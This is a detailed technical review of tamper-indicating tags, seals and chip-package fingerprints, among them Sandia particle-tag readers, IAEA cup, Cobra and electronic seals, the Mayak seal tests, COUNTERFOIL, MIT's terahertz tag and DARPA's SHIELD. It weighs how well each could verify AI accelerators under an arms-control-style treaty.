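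Merkle and colleagues ran 1,543 trials on three tags, removing the reader between readings. The system completed 86 percent of the trials, or about 1,330, and validated the tag in every one of those. In the other 14 percent, it failed to acquire or handle the data properly. About 160 of these failures, or 73 percent, occurred because the system did not recognise the printed label. Problems with image capture caused 25 percent and internal data handling caused 2 percent, while the particles caused none. The researchers suggested replacing the label with a more reliable barcode, and the tags that Sandia described in 2013 and 2014 have a binary code.

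The results are good evidence that a person can line up such a reader repeatedly. If the completed trials were independent, about 1,330 without a false rejection would put the true false-rejection rate below roughly 0.25 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But the trials were repeated readings of the same three tags, so they give little information about how much tags vary. Merkle and colleagues report no trials with a wrong tag, so the results don't show whether the system would reject one, and a program that accepted every tag would have produced the same results.

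### The 2014 handheld reader

Sandia designed the handheld reader for hosts who object to contact. Smartt and colleagues explained in 2013 that in some arrangements the host applies and reads the device while the inspector watches. A reader that does not touch the object can also be easier for the host to certify as safe, and it suits curved surfaces.

Their first plan for such a reader was to light the tag from six positions in three colours and focus at seven depths, taking 126 images in about 0.9 seconds. The range of depths would have kept a 15-millimetre tag sharp even if it tilted by two degrees, which raises one edge about half a millimetre above the other. The prototype that Smartt and colleagues reported in 2014 was simpler, with a four-megapixel camera and three lamps on a round frame with handles. The inspector held it about 10 centimetres above the tag, and a cable connected it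 to a desktop computer.

A handheld reader can shift in three directions and rotate about three axes. The prototype's software compared each video frame with features it had stored when the inspector first imaged the tag. From the matches it calculated the sideways shift and the rotation in the plane of the tag, and displayed them as two crosshairs for the inspector to bring together. It estimated height and tilt from focus, since one side of the picture is sharper than the other when the reader tilts, and displayed the result like the bubble in a spirit level. When all six measurements were within tolerance, the camera took about 100 frames in just over a second while the lamps flashed in sequence. The software kept the four sharpest frames for each lamp and compared them with the reference images.

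Smartt and colleagues thought that successfully aligning the reader was probably enough to verify the tag, because the crosshairs depend on features of that particular tag. Alignment alone would be a weak test, because all three lamps stay on and the software works with reduced images, so a flat picture of the combined pattern might pass. The reader tests the tilt of the flakes afterwards, with separate flashes.

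They tried the reader on two existing tags, using their arbitrary five percent threshold for a match.

| Comparison | Features that matched |
|---|---|
| Same tag, same lamp, later reading | 7.9% to 35.6% |
| Same tag, different lamp | 0.5% and 0.7% |
| Different tag | below 0.04% |

All 24 comparisons in the first row passed, but they appear to come from only two readings, because the reader keeps twelve images from each burst and the results list twelve for each tag. Three of the four images of one tag under one lamp scored below 10 percent, and Smartt and colleagues don't explain why. Two tags are too few to tell whether that was a rare bad case or whether one tag in ten would fall below the threshold. The trial also didn't cover tags that have spent years in the field.

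The threshold easily separates two ordinary tags, but a forger could pass it with an inaccurate copy. If a genuine tag scores 25 percent, a copy with only one fifth of its flakes right would score about 5 percent, assuming the matches are spread evenly over the image. Raising the threshold to 20 percent would exclude that copy, but it would also have rejected five of the 24 genuine images. A strict threshold would be practical only if steadier alignment or better matching narrowed the spread of genuine scores.

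The "counterfeit" in the trial was the other tag, though Smartt and colleagues described the trial as covering the case of a counterfeit. Testing how well the reader detects forgeries would require another team to make the best copies it could, with full access to the original tag and the reader. Inspectors would then have to read those copies alongside genuine tags that had aged in use.

### Newer readers and matching methods

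Both prototypes are now historical, and Sandia's later patents mostly concern the hardware and the alignment. Smartt and colleagues' patent on the handheld reader, granted in 2020, includes a version with red, green and blue lamps and a colour camera that captures all three colours at once, which would shorten the reading. It also describes a coloured-glass filter that would block more than 95 percent of visible light to prevent interference from room lighting.

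Sandia National Laboratories' *Augmented reality for reflective particle tag alignment* (2024) is a patent on a program that helps a user align a camera device, such as a phone or tablet, with the tag. The screen shows a virtual bombsight made of two digital reticles, and the user moves the device until they line up. This fixes the device's position in all six directions of movement without contact. Smartt and colleagues had built an early version for an Android tablet by 2013, using software made for video games. The program calculates the device's position from a printed mark on the tag. A forger could reproduce that mark, so successful alignment is no evidence that the tag is genuine, and inspectors must rely entirely on the comparison that follows.

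Savannah River National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, has used the same principle in a seal. Its paper *Hydra Tamper Indicating Seal* describes a clear acrylic cube that holds reflective particles in adhesive. A custom reader takes eight photographs of the cube under different lighting angles, two of each face it views. The laboratory tested these seals for 12 months in a nuclear materials store.

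Outside arms control, *Fast and Robust Speckle Pattern Authentication by Scale Invariant Feature Transform algorithm* (2025) applies SIFT, the feature-matching method that Gonzales and colleagues used, to the grainy patterns that form when light passes through a disordered material. In one experiment the researchers recorded 200 patterns from a layer of polystyrene nanoparticles, repeated the measurements later, and compared the two sets. Patterns made under the same conditions shared many recognisable points, while different patterns shared few or none. This supports using SIFT on random optical patterns in general, though a pattern of scattered light differs from an image of separate flakes.

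The machine-learning work closest to particle tags is on a tiny radio chip that detects whether someone has peeled it off an object. *A Packageless Anti-Tampering Tag Utilizing Unclonable Sub-THz Wave Scattering* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes mixing metal particles into the glue under the chip and measuring how they scatter very high-frequency radio waves. The researchers compared readings with a Siamese neural network, which turns each reading into a list of numbers. The network is trained to produce similar lists for two readings of the same glue pattern and dissimilar lists for readings of different patterns. After training on 820 pairs of readings, it correctly classified 152 of 153 test pairs.

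Lee and colleagues caution that they had little data and would need more for practical use. One error in 153 would mean about 6,500 errors in a million readings. That would be too many for a treaty under which each failed tag counts as a possible violation, unless inspectors could resolve most of them by rereading the tag. The test pairs also came from different glue samples rather than deliberate copies.

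A host with a copy of the trained network could search by computer for patterns that score as a match without reproducing the original particle by particle. The subtraction method is easier to reason about, because a low residue means that the two images are alike, pixel by pixel. For a verification chip, an inspecting party might reasonably use a network for help with alignment and damage assessment but base the final verdict on a simpler comparison.

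## Loop seals and adhesive seals in nuclear safeguards

An inspector can use a particle tag to identify an object, but not to check whether anyone has opened the container around it. For that, nuclear inspectors mostly use seals, which are simpler and cheaper. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verified 27,900 seals in 2021 and 26,000 in 2023.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a set of training slides, puts the agency's yearly use at about 18,000 metal cup seals, 12,000 adhesive seals, 1,500 VACOSS electronic seals and 1,200 fibre-optic Cobra seals. These numbers probably date from around 2006, because the cup, adhesive and Cobra seals add up to nearly the same total as the 30,000 non-electronic seals that Sandia gives for that year.

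All of these except the adhesive seals are loop seals. The inspector passes a wire or fibre through a hasp, a handle or a pair of holes, then fixes both ends inside a small body. To open the container, someone has to cut the loop or get an end out of the body, and either act should leave a trace.

### The cup seal and its successors

The IAEA has used the cup seal since 1966, when it adapted a design from the US Internal Revenue Service. The inspector threads both ends of the wire through holes in one half of a small metal cup and crimps a metal sleeve over them so that they can't slip back out. The other half of the cup then snaps on and hides the sleeve.

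Each seal gets its identifying marks before it is closed. In *TID Environmental Performance Testing In Support of the Mayak Fissile Material Storage Facility*, Tanner, Undem and colleagues (2002) followed the IAEA's procedure, melting dots of solder onto the inside of the cup, scratching a random design into them and photographing the result. When the seal's service ends, an inspector cuts the wire and takes the seal to the agency's headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the scratches and solder smears with the original photograph.

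A cheat who opens the container therefore leaves a cut wire, a damaged cup or a new cup with the wrong scratches. The scratches are inside the cup, so a forger has to open it to see what to copy, whereas the pattern on a particle tag is visible from the outside.

However, a full check uses up the seal. An inspector who wants to leave it in place can do little more than read its tiny serial number, look along the wire and tug on the seal. The IAEA handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) lists 19,662 seals detached and verified in 2009, and 8,532 verified in place. Staff compared the detached cups by eye, which the agency called very labour intensive. It planned to add a laser to read the fine texture of the metal and an electrical probe to detect a break in the wire.

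An inspector can check the Cobra seal entirely on site. Its loop is a cable of 64 plastic fibres, and its body is a single piece of clear polycarbonate. After inserting both ends of the cable into the body, the inspector tightens a hand tool that clamps them and drives a blade partway through the bundle, cutting some strands roughly at random. The inspector then shines light into the cable, which produces a pattern of bright and dark dots on the face of the seal, and photographs the pattern as the reference image. Anyone who cuts the cable can replace the seal with a new Cobra, but the blade will cut different strands, so the new pattern will not match the reference image.

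The Cobra never replaced the cup seal, probably because of cost and effort. Tanner and colleagues paid $32 for each Cobra body and about $1 for each cup, and the Cobra's camera and printer cost another $10,000. According to Sandia's slides, the Cobra also takes longer to install.

The IAEA's own replacement for the cup seal is the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, which it demonstrated in 2022. It is a loop seal of aluminium and polycarbonate, no larger than a coin, with no battery or electronics. An inspector can close it without tools. The agency etches unique patterns into the surfaces of its parts, and a handheld reader photographs them when the inspector attaches the seal and again at each check. The reader also logs the time, place and inspector for each check, which agency staff used to record by hand.

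The IAEA presents on-site checking mainly as a way to get results faster and cut paperwork. At least as important, an inspector who finds a forged seal on site can immediately ask to measure what is inside the container. Cup seals are checked in Vienna, so by the time staff there find a forgery, the host has had the container to itself since the inspector left. A seal that is not destroyed by inspection can also stay on the container, so inspectors can check it at every visit.

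The IAEA planned to expand use of the new seal from 2023 and eventually to retire the cup seal. The new seal was still gradually replacing the old one in the year to June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

### Electronic seals

A wire or plastic fibre seal shows that someone has opened the loop since the last visit. An electronic seal also records when the loop was opened. The IAEA's first electronic seal, VACOSS, dates from the late 1970s. Its successor, the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS), sends a pulse of light round a glass fibre about eight times a second and checks that it arrives. If the loop opens, the seal logs the date, the time and how long the loop stayed open.

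To bypass the loop without interrupting a pulse, someone would have to cut the fibre and splice in a detour within the eighth of a second between pulses. The fibre's light-carrying core is only 9 micrometres across, and in 2011 the IAEA knew of no way to splice it that quickly. The loop can be more than a kilometre long, so one seal can run through a whole row of containers.

An EOSS proves its identity with secret cryptographic keys instead of a random pattern. An attacker could try to open the housing and read the keys, so microswitches monitor the housing and a foil of fine wires lines the inside to detect drilling. If either detects an intrusion, the seal erases its keys and becomes useless. An emergency battery that lasts about ten years reserves enough power to erase them.

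An electronic loop seal can be opened and reused, so the host can open a container for planned work and close it again. The inspector later compares the seal's log with the openings the host declared. A data centre would probably need a reusable seal like this, because technicians replace faulty parts all the time and a single-use seal would require an inspector at every repair. *Material Sealing and Monitoring* (Hymel, 2014) lists timely detection as an advantage of electronic seals, and higher cost and periodic maintenance as disadvantages. The slides also describe Sandia's Remotely Monitored Sealing Array, which reports by radio, runs for at least five years on a battery and supports a loop of up to 50 metres.

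When two governments distrust each other, the type of cryptography in a seal determines whether both can safely check its data. According to Sandia's 2013 slides, the EOSS authenticates its data with triple DES, an older cipher in which the seal and its reader share a secret key. Anyone who can check such a message can also forge one, so the inspecting party can't safely give the host the means to check. The Remotely Monitored Sealing Array uses public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the seal can produce.

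The IAEA has begun to replace the EOSS with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, whose name suggests that it also uses public keys. By mid-2025 the IAEA had deployed the new seal in eight facilities in four countries. It finished designing a wireless version in 2024.

An electronic seal contains a processor, and however good the cryptography, both sides have to trust that the processor does what its maker claims. A verification chip poses the same problem. Using an electronic seal to guard such a chip could make sense if the seal's processor were much simpler and easier to examine, but both sides would still have to trust it. A crimped wire seal avoids this problem because it has no processor.

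### Adhesive seals

An adhesive seal is a label that the inspector presses across a joint, so that anyone who opens the joint has to peel, slit or tear it. The label has to change visibly and irreversibly when that happens, and manufacturers achieve this in several ways. The five products that Tanner and colleagues tested show the range:

- 3M's Confirm tape carries a logo in coated glass beads, set in a brittle layer that breaks up when someone disturbs it.
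- 3M's TED label has coloured indicators on facing layers. Peeling it hides one set and reveals another.
- MIKOH's SubScribe comes apart between its layers and reveals a honeycomb pattern.
- Alcan's label changes colour to reveal a hidden image.
- Koehler-Gibson's is a thin sheet of etched aluminium with an adhesive back.

Most of these products identify each label by a printed serial number or barcode, so a forger with access to the same label stock could print a replacement. Weeks and colleagues addressed this by adding reflective particles and signatures to their adhesive seals, which gave each seal a random pattern to photograph.

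Adhesive seals are the quickest to apply, but the surface has to be clean, which can require sanding, scraping and washing. Tanner and colleagues found that the hardest part was removing the previous seal completely. To check an applied seal, an inspector reads its number and looks closely for damage.

The IAEA limits adhesive seals to temporary use of 24 hours or less. The limit makes sense if the danger is a cheat with time to work on the glue. Sandia's slides mention research into inks that change colour permanently when someone uses solvents or extreme temperatures on a seal, which suggests that its engineers worry about these attacks. A host who controls a building for months could try both methods and practise on spare seals.

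### The Mayak tests

Tanner and colleagues at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) ran one of the few published comparisons of adhesive, fibre and metal seals. They were choosing seals for Mayak, where a Russian store for material from nuclear weapons might have to operate for 50 years. They tested five adhesive labels, the metal cup seal, the Cobra fibre seal and the E-Tag, a cup seal with a memory chip that provides an electronic serial number. They had no Russian seals to test.

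The testers started with 70 seals of each type. If all 70 passed, they could say with 90 percent confidence that the true failure rate was below 3.2 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would have required 230 of each type, which they considered impractical. A failure rate of 3.2 percent may be tolerable for a store with a modest number of containers, but on a million accelerators it would allow up to 32,000 seals to break without tampering, and each might look like a violation.

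Radiation caused no failures at the levels expected in the store. Neither did four days at −20°C, four days at 50°C, or ten days of cycling between 5°C and 50°C in humid air. A few adhesive seals bubbled in the cold and later recovered.

The seals performed differently in the mechanical tests. Tanner and colleagues hung a 23-kilogram weight from each loop seal for a minute, dropped a 2.3-kilogram weight 30 centimetres on a cord attached to the loop, and shook the seals at three frequencies. They dragged a weighted box with sandpaper on its underside across the adhesive seals. They also stuck six new labels of each kind on a drum weighing about 90 kilograms, shook it for a total of one hour, and dropped it one metre onto a hard surface.

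| Seal | Price each | Result of the mechanical tests |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cup | $1 | 1 failed the pull, 9 failed the drop |
| E-Tag | $10 | 1 failed the pull, 7 failed the drop |
| Cobra | $32 | 3 failed the pull |
| 3M Confirm | $0.44 | no failures, no scuffing |
| 3M TED | not given | no failures, a few scuffed |
| Alcan | not given | no failures, most scuffed |
| MIKOH SubScribe | $0.05–0.25 | no failures, most scuffed |
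| Koehler-Gibson | $0.67–0.97 | 2 of 6 came loose on the shaken drum |

The tamper tape did better in its tests than the fibre and metal seals did in theirs, and it costs a fraction of the price of a Cobra. The tests were different, though, and none of the labels had to hold a 23-kilogram weight. The drum tests also used only six labels of each kind, all fresh. Six passes out of six are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 32 percent at the same level of confidence.

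Most of the loop seals' failures also had simple causes. Every cup seal and E-Tag that failed had a sleeve with a single hole for both wires, which was harder to crimp than the two-hole version. The Cobra's hand tool broke about halfway through the preparation, so Tanner and colleagues closed the remaining Cobra seals with a hammer and a flat-blade screwdriver. All three Cobra failures were among the seals closed this way. In each, the cable had slipped back very slightly into the body. Inspectors missed this by eye and found it only when they compared the photographs and noticed a blur.

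Static electricity could disable the E-Tag's chip. Tanner and colleagues exposed ten chips to static discharges of 17,500 volts, half of what a person can generate by walking across a carpet, and eight could no longer output their serial numbers.

Tanner and colleagues recommended the cup seal for the containers, even though it had failed more often than the tape. They did not expect labels to survive handling or the long gaps between inspections. They ruled out the E-Tag because its reader and software would probably be obsolete long before the store closed. They chose the Cobra for boxes of monitoring equipment and reserved the Confirm tape for short absences, such as inspectors' lunch breaks.

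The tests covered only wear and tear, and Los Alamos National Laboratory separately studied how well the seals resisted deliberate attack. The climate tests stopped at 50°C, so they provide little evidence of how a label would hold up on an accelerator's lid.

### Newer loop seals

Most of the work since then has been on the seal's body. A cheat who can't reproduce a Cobra's dots might instead cut into the plastic, free the cable and repair the hole. The latest version, the Cobra V, has reflective particles moulded into the polycarbonate, and a single photograph records both their reflections and the fibre pattern. Smartt and Gastelum (2015), in *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey*, identify the particles as hematite, the mineral in Sandia's tags, and expect any penetration of the body to disturb them irreversibly.

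Sandia National Laboratories' *Ceramic Seal* describes a loop seal with a body of brittle alumina. Forcing it open is likely to leave fragments that are hard to put back together. Electronics inside the seal monitor a spiral conducting track that breaks if a drill goes through it. The outer coating glows in an irregular pattern under ultraviolet light, and an inspector can photograph the pattern with an iPhone in a printed frame. The wire locks in place as the inspector threads it through a winding path, so there is no sleeve to crimp badly. Sandia and Savannah River National Laboratory were making and testing these seals in 2016.

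Sandia's more recent Puck seal has no electronics. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (Smartt, Corbin and colleagues, 2023) describes a disc 30 millimetres across and 15 millimetres high, with an airtight shell around a mixture that permanently turns black when exposed to oxygen. Drilling or cracking the shell lets air in, and pulling out the wire is meant to break an internal part and also let air in. An inspector could see the colour change without a reading device, but the seal still needs a unique identifier to rule out a replacement.

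The hard part is getting a wire into an airtight body. Smartt and colleagues plan to push it through a plug filled with liquid adhesive, which hardens in about two minutes under an ultraviolet penlight. In early tests the plug leaked unless the team coated it with epoxy, and air seemed to travel in through the wire. Such a leak would make an untouched seal look tampered with. The adhesive also couldn't hold the wire against the IAEA's required load of 30 kilograms, so the team added a mechanical catch. The prototype was still incomplete in May 2023.

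The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) still lists more secure and efficient containment technologies among the things the agency wants outside help with, but not among its 17 top priorities.

### One reader for several seals

If each type of seal needs its own reader, inspectors have a lot of equipment to carry, and both sides have a lot to examine before they trust it. The reader that Weeks and colleagues built at Savannah River works with several types. It has an ordinary digital camera on a plastic body and a box in front with four lamps that light the seal from four directions. Adapters hold a Cobra or a small seal called the QuickSeal in the same position each time. For an adhesive seal, the inspector presses the front of the box flat against the surface. A switch turns the camera on when the seal is in place, and one button takes the whole set of pictures.

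Weeks and colleagues used adapters to photograph tags and seals in November 2011, in an international exercise that simulated the dismantling of a nuclear weapon. In earlier exercises, inspectors had taken the photographs freehand, and lining up two pictures on a computer could take minutes. The 2011 exercise involved more than 100 tags and seals with several pictures of each, too many to compare at that rate. The adapters made the pictures consistent enough to compare directly, and members of the host's team took good pictures with no training.

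The project also shows how quickly readers become obsolete. The team chose a single-lens reflex camera because that design changes slowly, but the manufacturer discontinued their model before the reader was finished, and by the time of the exercise they were using a third model. The models were similar enough to need only small adjustments. Still, an agreement meant to last decades would have to allow for new readers, and someone would have to show that each new one still matched the old reference images.

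### Where a loop can go

An intact loop seal doesn't show that a container stayed closed if the container can be opened without disturbing the seal. Tanner and colleagues found this problem at Mayak when they built a full-size model of the cover that would close each storage tube. A cup seal fitted the recess in the cover, but someone could quite possibly have lifted the cover and put it back without touching the seal. The Cobra seal's cable was too thick for the hole, and its body would have stuck out above the surface. Two more holes and a small box welded to the tube would have solved the problem, but the changes would have cost too much and delayed construction. They concluded that no internationally accepted seal would work there, although the two governments' protocol required one.

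A chip package is harder to seal with a loop because it has nothing to put the loop through. An accelerator's lid is glued to its substrate all the way round, and a hole through both would have to avoid the wiring. Loops suit the larger assemblies around the chip, since a server tray has handles and latches and an accelerator module has screw holes. A loop through a hole in the tray and another in the chassis would show whether anyone had slid the tray out, provided the tray can't move while the loop is closed. The seal bodies are also better sized for a server than for a package. A Puck would reach about halfway across a large accelerator and would hide most small chips completely.

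Sealing servers rather than individual accelerators also reduces the number of seals. Checking one seal on each of a million accelerators once a year would require nearly 40 times as many checks as the IAEA made in 2023. With one seal per eight-accelerator server, the same million accelerators would require about five times as many.

Moving the seal outwards means the inspector has to trust the walls. Smartt and Gastelum point out that a seal on an opening gives no evidence if someone drills through the side. For some casks of spent nuclear fuel, the IAEA scans the surface with a laser and compares the cracks, pits and dents with an earlier scan to check that nobody has cut the metal and welded it shut. A server case is thin sheet metal with ventilation holes, and the host or its supplier will usually have made it. Any enclosure for treaty use would need walls designed to show damage, such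 as anodised aluminium, where a cut exposes bare metal that is hard to disguise.

Sealing bolts can secure a joint without a loop. The IAEA uses them in place of ordinary lid bolts on underwater containers of spent fuel. Each contains a random arrangement of metal discs, which an inspector reads with ultrasound, and a part that breaks if anyone tries to remove the bolt. The inspector can still identify the bolt after this part breaks. Screws often hold an accelerator's cooling plate in place, so a much smaller sealing bolt might seal the plate to the module.

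An adhesive seal is the only one of these devices that could go on the package itself. It could run from the lid over the glued joint and onto the edge of the substrate, so that lifting the lid would tear it. The exposed edge may be only a few millimetres wide and often carries small components, leaving little room for a seal. The seal would also have to last for years at high temperature, whereas the IAEA trusts such seals for a day. A strip of particle-filled resin might last longer than tape, but the lid and the substrate expand by different amounts as the chip heats and cools, so a film brittle enough to reveal an opening could crack without tampering. A seal on the lid also would not protect the underside, where someone could unsolder the package and cut into the substrate.

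A small moulded chip has no joint for an adhesive seal to cross, so evidence that someone had reached the die would have to come from damage to the epoxy or from something the chip's maker had put inside.

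## Fingerprints and tags made for chip packages

Chip buyers have worked on both possibilities because they have their own counterfeiting problem. Dealers strip used chips from scrapped boards and sell them as new, or print a higher speed grade on a slow part. In February 2014, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, linked more than one million suspect parts to known supply-chain compromises over the previous two years (DARPA 2014). A component may change hands 15 times before installation, so a paper record of its owners is hard to maintain.

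Some researchers identify a package by a pattern it already has, while others stick a tag on the package or put one inside. Nakra, Wu and Wong (2024) call these intrinsic and extrinsic identifiers in *SoK*, a survey of fingerprints taken from the surface of paper. The two kinds are much the same as the intrinsic and applied tags of arms control. An intrinsic pattern adds nothing to the chip and can't be peeled off by a cheat, but the inspecting party has to rely on whatever randomness the factory produced.

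### Reading the package's own surface

*COUNTERFOIL* (Dhanuskodi, Li and Holcomb, 2020) showed that images from a $40 microscope camera are enough to recognise an individual moulded chip by the texture of its plastic.

Part of that texture comes from the mould, whose slightly rough inner face leaves its imprint on the hardening epoxy. Residue builds up in the mould between cleanings, so the imprint changes over time. The rest comes from the moulding compound, at least 75 percent of which is filler such as crushed quartz or alumina. The filler grains are 20 to 100 micrometres across and end up in no fixed arrangement. The epoxy also shrinks, cracks and traps voids as it cures. The resulting bumps and pits are only a few micrometres high or deep.

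The packaging house enrols each chip once the plastic has cured. A worker sticks on a small label with a machine-readable square code, which gives the chip's number and shows the software where to look. The camera photographs the label and the bare plastic near it. The software picks out up to 1,000 distinctive points per square millimetre within a window two millimetres wide, and stores each point's description and position. The packaging house signs this record with a private cryptographic key and puts the signed record in a database.

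A buyer's software reads the label, fetches the record and checks the signature with the matching public key to confirm that nobody has altered the record. It then compares the record with a new photograph of the plastic. A label moved to another chip will fail this comparison because the plastic around it will be different.

The comparison resembles the feature matching that Sandia used on particle tags, but it replaces SIFT with a faster algorithm called ORB. The software uses the 50 clearest pairs of matching points to calculate how the camera's view has changed. The score is the number of enrolled points that then have a match within two pixels of their expected positions.

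The whole check takes less than 150 milliseconds. Machines that place chips on circuit boards typically take 720 milliseconds to two seconds per part, so a factory could check every chip without slowing its line. Each record takes up about one megabyte, so the records for a million chips would fit on one ordinary hard drive.

### How well the texture identifies a chip

Dhanuskodi and colleagues ran their main test on 92 memory chips, 52 of one model and 40 of another. They enrolled each chip with one camera and verified it with a second camera of the same make. To imitate a counterfeiter who swaps labels, they compared chips with the records of different chips 5,000 times. The system perfectly separated genuine chips from chips made in a different mould.

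Telling apart chips from the same mould is a harder test, because they share the part of their texture that comes from the mould. It simulates a forgery made with a stolen or perfectly copied mould. Each chip has its mould's code on the underside, which let the researchers identify chips from the same mould. They tested two chip models with two makes of camera. In the worst of the four combinations, a threshold that accepted 90 percent of genuine chips also accepted 10 percent of other chips from the same mould.

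Much of that error came from the photography. When the researchers aligned the chips carefully under the camera, genuine chips of the harder model averaged 825 matched points and never scored below 603, while different chips from the same mould averaged 113 and never scored above 277. Unrelated chips share only about four points by chance, so a stolen mould would help a forger, but the forged chips would average only about 14 percent of a genuine chip's score. A treaty inspector with a docking reader could probably align chips this well.

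The researchers also estimated how often two chips from different moulds would match by accident. They set the threshold at 48 points, the lowest genuine score in the main test, and assumed that each of about 3,900 enrolled points had a one in 1,000 chance of being falsely matched. This gave a probability of about one in 10³⁵. As with particle tags, the estimate rules out coincidence but does not cover deliberate copying.

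The texture is durable. To wear it down, the researchers put chips in a hobbyist's rock tumbler with water and the coarsest silicon carbide grit used for tumbling. After an hour the chips were visibly worn, but a few hundred points still matched, and most readings cleared a threshold that would reject 95 percent of other chips from the same mould. An hour at 170°C did not change the match score. That test doesn't reproduce years of heating and cooling, but on a chip that runs hot, the package's plastic is likely to outlast the original resin in Sandia's particle tags, which softens at 50°C.

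A smaller trial covered ten more package types, with five chips of each. For a flat 100-pin plastic package, comparisons of the same chip averaged 281 matched points and comparisons of different chips averaged five. For a ceramic package, the averages were 358 and four. The smallest plastic package had room for a window of only 0.2 square millimetres, and its averages were 12 and two.

The method failed on two packages with reflective surfaces. A metal can produced no matches at all. A wafer-level package, which has almost no housing around the silicon, averaged three matching points in comparisons of the same chip and two in comparisons of different chips. The method may also fail on AI accelerators, since most have a plated metal lid and the rest expose polished silicon. A different reader, such as the laser that the IAEA planned for its cup seals, might do better on metal, but it would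 still identify only the lid.

### An attacker who does not need a profit

Dhanuskodi and colleagues designed COUNTERFOIL against counterfeiters who forge chips for money, and explicitly excluded governments that might spend heavily to sabotage a particular system. Several of COUNTERFOIL's protections depend on the counterfeiter giving up once a forgery costs more than the chip will sell for.

Putting a counterfeit die into a genuine package destroys a good chip to make a single fake, so a counterfeiter has no reason to do it. But a host that wanted to replace an approved verification chip would willingly destroy the original. COUNTERFOIL assumes that nobody can easily swap the die, and Dhanuskodi and colleagues point out that the SHIELD and DNA-marking schemes described below make the same assumption.

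The fineness of the texture is another protection, because a forger has to reproduce features about 10 micrometres across. The dots from a high-end 2,400-dpi printer are 10.6 micrometres wide, and a printer needs many dots to draw a shape reliably, so this would stop a dealer with an office printer. But a state with a chip industry has tools that draw patterns hundreds of times finer, and Bauder's rule at Sandia was that a forger can duplicate any surface feature. The forger might not need to reproduce the relief, because COUNTERFOIL takes only one photograph per check. A flat print with the right light and dark spots might be enough, whereas a particle-tag reader changes the lighting to detect flat copies.

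The system also relies on the packaging house to enrol only legitimate chips, which is a problem if the house belongs to one of the treaty's parties.

Dhanuskodi and colleagues tested whether a stolen mould could defeat COUNTERFOIL, but did not try to build a forgery by other means. That is still more than many fingerprinting studies have done. Nakra and colleagues found that researchers often assume paper textures cannot be cloned, and knew of no earlier study that explicitly justified the assumption. COUNTERFOIL works on small moulded packages, where it would be least useful to a treaty because such a package might hold a verification chip and a single good forgery could be enough. It probably does not work on accelerators, where a host would need thousands of forgeries.

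A fingerprint taken from below the surface would be harder to copy by printing. *Terahertz time-domain spectroscopy (THz-TDS) fingerprinting for integrated circuit (IC) identification* (2024) describes using machine learning to identify individual chips from the way their packaging affects terahertz waves, which lie between microwaves and infrared light. These waves pass through many plastics, so the reading could include material inside the package, but an accelerator's metal lid would block them.

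### MIT's terahertz tag

The radio tag that Lee and colleagues built at MIT identifies the glue between itself and the object. Ruonan Han, who leads the group, got the idea partly from a car wash, according to MIT News' *This tiny, tamper-proof ID tag can authenticate almost anything*. The car wash's membership tag, stuck to his windscreen, was made of paper that would tear if anyone tried to move it to another car. Han objected that a solvent could dissolve the glue and free the tag intact.

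The MIT tag is a bare silicon chip of 4.2 square millimetres. Its glue contains metal particles about 300 micrometres across. The tag works as follows:

1. The reader sends a wave at 263 gigahertz, with a wavelength of about a millimetre. A small antenna on the chip receives it.
2. The chip passes half of the power to one of its narrow metal slots, which launches the wave down through the silicon and into the glue.
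3. The particles scatter the wave, and another slot picks up part of what comes back.
4. The chip shifts the signal's frequency by a few hundred kilohertz and returns it to the reader. The shift lets the reader tell this signal from the reflection off the object's surface.
5. The chip repeats the process with other slots. There are two places to launch the wave, two directions to steer it and four slots to collect it, which makes 16 combinations.

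The 16 responses, measured over a range of frequencies, form the fingerprint. Light-sensitive cells on the chip's surface power it, so it needs no battery. The reader must be within about four centimetres and at an angle of less than 10 degrees.

It is a kind of particle tag read by radio instead of a camera, and it has some clear advantages over Sandia's version. It would fit on packages too narrow for a tag 15 millimetres square. Its angle limit is looser than even the handheld particle reader's six-degree tilt tolerance, though the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Its particles are hidden under the silicon, while a forger can study a reflective particle tag through a microscope. An X-ray would probably reveal the metal particles, but the forger would still have to arrange new ones in three dimensions.

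The pattern has much less detail, however. Only about 50 particles of that size fit side by side under the chip, compared with the thousands of flakes in a reflective particle tag. Unlike a film of resin and hematite, this tag also contains electronics that someone has to trust. Its chip steps through the same 16 combinations every time, so a host could record all the responses and try to replace it with a chip that plays them back.

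The published accuracy of 99.34 percent comes from the 153 test pairs discussed earlier, and the way the researchers produced those pairs limits what the result means. Han explains in *MIT Anti-Tampering THz-ID Technology* that they needed to change the glue easily, so they mounted the chip over a hole in a circuit board and pressed it against a series of prepared glue surfaces on 3D-printed holders. They also supplied the chip's clock signal from outside and measured the responses with laboratory instruments.

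This showed that the chip can distinguish between glue patterns, but it did not test the attack the tag is meant to stop. Testing that would require gluing a tag to an object, removing it as carefully as possible, sticking it to a second object and checking whether the reader detected the transfer. Han told MIT News that the responses are impossible to duplicate as long as the counterfeiter destroys the glue interface. A cheat who cut off the top of the package with the tag still on it would leave the interface intact.

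### DARPA's SHIELD dielet

DARPA wanted a tag that could go inside the package, where a counterfeiter could not reach it without causing damage. In 2014 it launched SHIELD, a programme to develop a "dielet", a chip 100 micrometres square. According to DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense*, the dielet had to carry strong encryption, draw its power from an external probe and be too fragile to remove whole. It also had to contain unpowered sensors that would register attempts to unsolder the host chip, open its package or image it, which would make the dielet a seal as well as a tag.

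Kane, Braun and colleagues, in *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD)*, describe the version built by SRI International, a research institute in California. Each dielet holds a 64-bit identity number and a 256-bit secret key. The maker programs in both while the dielet is still part of a silicon wafer, and gives a copy of the key to a central server. To check a chip, an inspector holds a reader near it. The server sends a random challenge, the dielet encrypts it with its key, and the server checks the answer. A recorded answer won't work later because the next challenge will be different. The exchange takes one to two seconds, including the internet connection.

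SRI placed a dielet in a small well in the package of a working programmable chip from Xilinx and authenticated it with an Android device. DARPA official Serge Leef told AFCEA, a US military electronics association, that the dielet cost less than a penny. Existing security devices started at 25 cents.

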